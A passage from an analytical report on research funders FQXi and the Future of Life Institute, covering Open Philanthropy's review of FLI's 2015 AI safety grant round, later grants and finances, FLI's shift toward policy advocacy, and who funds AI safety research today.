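Open Philanthropy called the panel strong and was happy with its decisions, which it thought were based on the quality of the proposals and didn't unduly favour either mainstream academics or people already in AI safety. It was also impressed by the proposals, especially given the short schedule and unusual topic. This praise is informed but hardly independent, since an Open Philanthropy adviser sat on the panel and FLI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before publication.

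Open Philanthropy criticised the round because some applicants didn't know which kinds of research were eligible, and others were unsure whether they were supposed to negotiate the 15% overhead cap with their universities. It thought that more planning, more time and advice from AI researchers familiar with such competitions would have helped. FLI was then run entirely by volunteers, which kept its costs down but which Open Philanthropy considered somewhat risky.

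The worst problem was probably the size of the grants. FLI had advertised projects of $100,000 and up. Then, on the advice of first-round reviewers, it told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Smaller budgets let the panel fund more teams, but finalists still had to write proposals of up to 15 pages, for less money than the call had advertised. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed, but some other applicants from leading institutions, with strong proposals, dropped out between the two stages.

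Open Philanthropy never asked the people who left why they did, so it could only suggest that small budgets were part of the cause. It suspected that the same pressure helped explain why deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. If so, the loss outweighed the savings, because deep learning was already at the cutting edge in 2015 and went on to produce the systems that AI safety researchers now worry about most. The experience also shows a weakness in rating proposals by impact per dollar, as FQXi does. This favors people who can work cheaply, while the researchers a new field most needs may have better-paid alternatives.

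Communication between the two organisations was also harder because FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for funds while helping it judge whether the proposals deserved them. After the first stage, FLI passed on an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of reviewers. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals themselves, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied.

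### What came of the grants

A year and a half into the projects, FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy used these numbers only as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across AI safety. They are a poor guide to anything else, since attending a workshop counts as much as organising one.

AI Impacts, a small project that studies when advanced AI might arrive and how suddenly, is the clearest example of what a grant could pay for. It received $49,310 from FLI. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a grant of $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. The project had urgently needed money, so the grant very likely mattered. But FLI was keeping this work going more than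 starting it, because much of what the project proposed was already under way, including an estimate of the brain's computing power and a collection of historical cases of abrupt technological progress.

Three other grants went to people studying how AI systems could learn what humans value: Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Owain Evans at Oxford and Paul Christiano. In what was very likely Christiano's project, an AI system would predict what a human overseer would have done and act accordingly, without consulting the overseer every time. The proposal identified two difficulties: the system might predict wrongly and cause harm, and people might be unable to oversee tasks too complex for them to understand unaided.

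The obvious way to track such grants is to look for papers whose authors thank FLI for funding. An acknowledgement is good evidence that the grant reached the people who did the work and that they connected it with that paper. It doesn't show what share of the work FLI paid for, which matters when authors thank several funders, or whether they would have written the paper without the grant. Searching acknowledgements also misses some of the effects a field-building grant is meant to have, such as a student choosing the subject because a supervisor had funding.

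Open Philanthropy tried to judge what difference the grants made. It considered four projects particularly likely to help the field grow, and found nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the round. It thought that at least some of the six policy and strategy projects would probably have gone ahead anyway, as would similar versions of eight projects by people in effective altruism, a movement that already took AI risk seriously. Its staff had not examined the projects in depth and had low confidence in the ratings, and one staff member, Daniel Dewey, had helped FLI run the round. Even so, this is closer to a test of additionality, meaning how much the work depended on the grant, than anything FQXi has published about its own awards.

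About eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. It judged from their first-year reports that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is a respectable record for marginal projects and suggests the panel could have spent somewhat more without a sharp fall in quality. But a first-year report can't show much about a project's eventual value, and grantees have reason to describe their progress favourably.

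Open Philanthropy also came away more worried that researchers were presenting work they would have done anyway as AI safety. FQXi's themes raise the same suspicion, but the danger is greater when a funder is trying to create a field. A physicist who describes old work in terms of information is at least still working on foundations. If an AI researcher does the equivalent, the new field gains a nominal member but no new research. FLI's reviewers could read what applicants planned to do, but FLI had said it wanted people with no record in the subject, which made it harder to tell whether an applicant was really changing direction or just relabelling old work.

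The effects outside the funded projects could be larger but are even harder to attribute. The round supported a workshop that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran at a major machine learning conference in 2016, and Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field. Russell persuaded the NSF to include language similar to FLI's in one of its own calls for proposals. An NSF official had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter, but Open Philanthropy couldn't tell whether the grants had also played a part and so helped to close the gap that FLI was set up to fill.

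## What happened to each institute after its first gift

FQXi raises money one round at a time and hasn't run a large round since 2020. FLI received a single gift in 2021 that made further fundraising almost unnecessary, and has since put more of its effort into policy and public campaigns.

### FQXi's later rounds

Templeton's first gift launched the open rounds of 2006 and 2008. FQXi has run eight more large rounds since then, each with a theme. The totals below are sums of the awards on FQXi's public list.

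| Year | Theme | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | The Nature of Time | 23 | $1.98 million |
| 2013 | Physics of Information | 37 | $3.00 million |
| 2015 | The Physics of What Happens | 22 | $2.00 million |
| 2016 | Physics of the Observer | 22 | $1.89 million |
| 2018 | Agency in the Physical World | 24 | $2.00 million |
| 2019 | Intelligence in the Physical World | 14 | $1.48 million |
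| 2019 | Information As Fuel | 6 | $6.99 million |
| 2020 | Consciousness in the Physical World | 20 | $1.80 million |

The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a sister charity of the John Templeton Foundation, was the only donor to the largest of these rounds, giving $9 million according to its *Information as Fuel Grant Program*. The John Templeton Foundation backed the 2013 round on information, and the Fetzer Franklin Fund joined FQXi for the one on consciousness. FQXi's *Programs* also credits individuals and corporate partners. Even so, the two Templeton charities seem to have funded nearly half of the $21 million that FQXi awarded after 2008, and perhaps more.

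FQXi's tax filings, which the news organisation ProPublica publishes, show how much its income has fallen.

| Year | Income | Charitable spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $11.72 million | $2.41 million | $11.62 million |
| 2019 | $5.83 million | $5.19 million | $0.43 million |
| 2020 | $4.88 million | $4.92 million | $0.36 million |
| 2021 | $1.64 million | $1.72 million | $0.25 million |
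| 2022 | $3.23 million | $1.53 million | $1.94 million |
| 2023 | $0.29 million | $0.75 million | $1.48 million |
| 2024 | $0.02 million | $0.48 million | $1.19 million |

These figures leave out money in FQXi's donor-advised fund, which is how the institute could report an income of $472,000 in 2013 and still award $3 million in grants. Charitable spending includes some running costs as well as grants. Net assets fell by $11.2 million in 2019, although spending exceeded income by only $25,000. FQXi probably counted the whole $9 million Templeton grant as income in 2018, then changed its accounting and counted it again as it spent the money.

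In 2024 FQXi received $16,183 in contributions and spent $487,000. At that rate its reserves would run out around mid-2027. The newest small grants listed in FQXi's *Fulcrum Grant Awardees* date from 2023, and FQXi says it is raising funds for future rounds of both its large and small grants.

FQXi may also face competition from its oldest donor. From 2026 the John Templeton Foundation will give more than $60 million for questions about intelligence, including whether it might be "written into the fabric of reality itself", according to Arizona State University's *John Templeton Foundation Grant Program*. The topic is close to FQXi's 2019 theme, but this time the foundation is taking applications itself. A donor with its own staff and reviewers needs an intermediary mainly for the credibility that independent scientists give to funding decisions.

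### What irregular rounds mean for researchers

According to its FAQs, FQXi runs large rounds "as and when we are able to obtain funding", which makes the institute hard to plan around. A doctoral student needs several years of support, and a postdoctoral researcher usually needs two or three. A supervisor can't promise that support if the funder doesn't know when its next round will open or what the theme will be.

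Some researchers did get nearly steady support. Raphael Bousso won a grant in every round from 2008 to 2016, and the Cambridge cosmologist John Barrow won one in every round from 2010 to 2018. But both were professors with permanent posts, who could have kept their jobs through a gap between grants. FQXi's preference for part-time work makes sense because someone who spends a fifth of their time on a project can lose the grant without losing their job. The drawback is that the institute can rarely support a young researcher through the years when they choose a specialism.

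The funding gap since 2020 matters most for research that nobody else will fund. Mile Gu, a physicist at Nanyang Technological University, shared FQXi grants in 2016, 2018 and 2019. He wrote in a testimonial for FQXi that no funding agency in Singapore would support research this foundational. If he is right, the need FQXi was set up to meet remains, but the institute has no money to meet it.

### How one gift freed FLI from fundraising

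FLI could easily have gone the same way. Its second round of grants, in 2018, gave $2 million for work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. By 2020 its income had dropped to $482,000, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Open Philanthropy had helped keep it going with four general support grants totaling $626,000 between 2016 and 2020.

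In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made what FLI calls a "major unconditional contribution" in cryptocurrency. FLI received $670.5 million in contributions that year, presumably almost all from him. It recorded a loss of $124 million on assets it sold in 2021, but still ended the year with $537 million, roughly 80 times what it had awarded in its first round. In 2022 it recorded a further loss of $90 million on assets it sold.

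A year later FLI's own net assets were down to $11.6 million, but it hadn't spent the fortune on research. FLI's *2023 financial statement* records $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2022, compared with $9.9 million in 2023, so most of the money probably went to related charities that now hold it as an endowment. One of these, the Lightcone Foundation, gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025, according to FLI's *Financial Statements*. Aguirre, now FLI's executive director, sits on both boards. For 2024, FLI reported a total income of about $85,000, but its tax filing shows contributions of $21.1 million, which presumably include transfers from the endowment.

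FLI is now better protected from donors' influence than FQXi has ever been. Buterin has no role in its decisions, according to FLI's *Finances* page, and the institute refuses money from governments, large technology companies and AI companies. That includes Musk's SpaceXAI, although Musk paid for FLI's first grants. Jaan Tallinn, a past donor, votes as one of FLI's five directors. An earlier version of the page named him as the one donor who influenced FLI's positions. The current version adds that he is bound by the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

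But donors can also act as a check. Templeton could have refused FQXi a second gift if the first had gone badly, whereas nobody outside FLI now has similar power over it. The five directors listed in FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) are its five founders, so the board had no independent directors. A large endowment makes such directors more important, because the founders can ignore fashion and pressure but also persist with a mistake for a long time.

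### A letter of intent that FLI withdrew

In 2022, FLI signed a letter of intent for a $100,000 grant, made outside an open competition, to a foundation linked to Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish online newspaper. The Swedish magazine Expo reported on the letter in January 2023. FLI said it had already rejected the proposal after looking further into the organisation.

FLI's checks stopped the money, but only after FLI had signed a written offer. The newspaper's politics were publicly known, and a basic search before the letter went out should have been enough. The 2015 proposals had to pass outside review and then a community foundation's checks. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of AI might not have recognised a Swedish newspaper, but in a competition FLI would at least have had to show the proposal to someone else before making an offer. An institute that wants to make grants outside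 its rounds could get much of the same protection by having one outsider approve each offer before anyone signs it.

### Fellowships and calls on FLI's own subjects

FLI used part of the Buterin money to return to research funding. In 2021 it announced a $25 million multi-year programme on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), with fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in technical AI safety. The doctoral fellowships pay tuition, a stipend and research costs throughout a student's studies. FLI can afford this steady support, which FQXi can't offer, because it knows where next year's money is coming from. The 2024 class had only two doctoral and two postdoctoral fellows. That year FLI also launched a doctoral fellowship on AI governance between the United States and China.

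FLI's calls for proposals have moved further from the 2015 model. One call in 2024 sought research on how AI might affect the United Nations' goals on poverty, health, energy and climate. It drew more than 100 applications, mostly from poorer countries, and FLI gave ten applicants $15,000 each. Another call funded six designs for global institutions to govern advanced AI. More recent calls, listed in FLI's *Our work*, cover the distribution of power, an international agreement on AI, the views of traditional religions, and public engagement. FLI also funds people who make videos and other digital media about AI.

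Aguirre told Filan in February 2025 that FLI had issued a call for research on the concentration of power because many people worried about it but few were studying it. He meant power held by a few AI companies, by governments that use AI for surveillance, or by AI systems to which people have handed over their decisions. FLI also funds work on the security of computing hardware, which he expected to happen anyway but "much later than we would like". Funding research because it would otherwise come too late is a looser test than FQXi's, which is whether the research would otherwise happen at all. The looser test seems reasonable where a delay could be dangerous, but it lets a funder justify almost anything useful, because most research could be done sooner.

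The largest grants that FLI highlighted for 2024 went to organisations rather than university research projects. It gave $1.85 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists for work on AI and global risks such as nuclear war. The six highlighted grants totalled $4.15 million. Only one went to a university, the University of Virginia, which received $109,564 for Anton Korinek's research on the economics of AI. The list leaves out the fellowships and some smaller awards, so it understates FLI's academic funding.

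FLI's spending then grew from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025, and its grants rose from $8.4 million to $26.7 million. Spending on media and outreach roughly tripled, to $5.8 million. Grants still became a larger share of the budget, so advocacy hasn't crowded them out. But the accounts don't divide the grants by purpose, and FLI now counts funding public campaigns as grant-making.

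### Whether a research funder should campaign

Aguirre told Filan that FLI does much more policy work than it used to, and that since 2023 it has taken "a little bit more of an advocacy role". He dated the change to the open letter of that March, which called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. FLI had already taken positions on nuclear and autonomous weapons, but the letter went more directly against what the big AI companies wanted. The interview was friendly, and Filan had appeared as part of FLI's grants team when it announced the $25 million programme, according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Future of Life Institute's $25M Grants Program for Existential Risk Reduction*.

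The change had also begun before the Buterin gift. In 2016 FLI was already planning a campaign to persuade universities and cities not to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 that year but explained its doubts in *Future of Life Institute*. It thought FLI had brought attention and credibility to AI risk, but wasn't sure that other causes needed the same thing, and expected the campaign to have only a weak effect on nuclear policy. The Buterin gift increased the scale of FLI's campaigning. By 2026 FLI was running a national advertising campaign in the United States for AI regulation, and its home page carried the slogan "Fighting for a human future".

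There is a good case that FLI was right to move on from grant-making, which was only a means to its aim. If an institute exists to do what others neglect, it should move on once they catch up. Few people funded AI safety research in 2015, so a grant round was an obvious use of $6 million. By 2023 the AI companies were racing each other, and more research would have done little good if nobody required them to use it. FLI's older role had also become harder. Aguirre recalled that the heads of the leading AI laboratories used to sit in one room and agree with each other, but by 2025 some were "bitter rivals".

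The objection is that a funder that campaigns for a policy is no longer a credible judge of research on that policy. FLI wants to halt the development of artificial general intelligence, and it publishes an index in which independent experts grade AI companies on safety. Suppose a researcher wanted to study whether a pause would make AI more dangerous, perhaps by letting less careful developers catch up. FLI's reviewers might judge the proposal fairly, but the researcher could still doubt that they would and apply elsewhere. Woit's criticism of FQXi applies more strongly to FLI, because FQXi's founders were only known to be interested in the multiverse, while FLI has declared which policy it wants. People who work at AI companies, or hope to, have a further reason not to apply. The damage would be hard to measure because there is no record of the people who never apply.

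FLI has also funded groups that it campaigns with. It gave $250,000 to Encode, a youth group that had joined its campaign against deepfakes, and $294,160 to The Elders, a group of former world leaders with whom it had published an open letter. Funding allies is not improper, but a peer-reviewed competition has a different purpose. FLI describes its current calls, contests and collaborations as "in direct support of FLI internal projects and initiatives", whereas in 2015 it invited researchers to propose their own ideas within a broad field.

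The case for FLI moving into policy seems stronger than the case for running everything from one organisation. FLI could campaign freely and still let a separate body, with its own board and reviewers, run its technical grants. This would not be unusual for FLI, which has already set up several related charities, including one that helps to start new organisations. The fellowships would benefit most, because students can still be associated with their funder when they start their first job.

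### Who funds AI safety research now

Technical AI safety has much richer backers than it had in 2015. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, called for proposals in the field and expected to spend about $40 million on them, around six times what FLI awarded in its first round. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project with about £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. Its partners included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

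A small institute that repeated FLI's 2015 call today would mostly compete with these funders for the same applicants. It would do better to fund work that they are badly placed to support, such as research on the concentration of power. A government may be reluctant to pay for research on how governments could abuse AI, and a fund with AI companies among its partners is poorly suited to support research on whether those companies have become too powerful. An institute that takes no money from governments or AI companies can fund both kinds of research, provided researchers believe that it will accept whatever they find.

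Small funders can also be quicker. In 2026, Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help to make AI safe. It promised an application that takes less than an hour and a final decision within eight weeks. FLI announced its first round of grants four months after the deadline, and FQXi's 2013 grants started more than seven months after the deadline. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines grants with office space and computing power in San Francisco and Berlin. For someone without a university post, the space and computing power could matter more than a slightly larger grant.

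Even FLI's newer subjects are attracting other funders. In September Humanity AI (2026) announced $10 million for American non-profits whose projects let workers, students and artists shape how AI is used. This funding is close to the public engagement that FLI has been paying for, though it doesn't cover technical safety. An institute that exists to fund neglected subjects has to keep checking whether others still neglect them, including the subjects it chose most recently.
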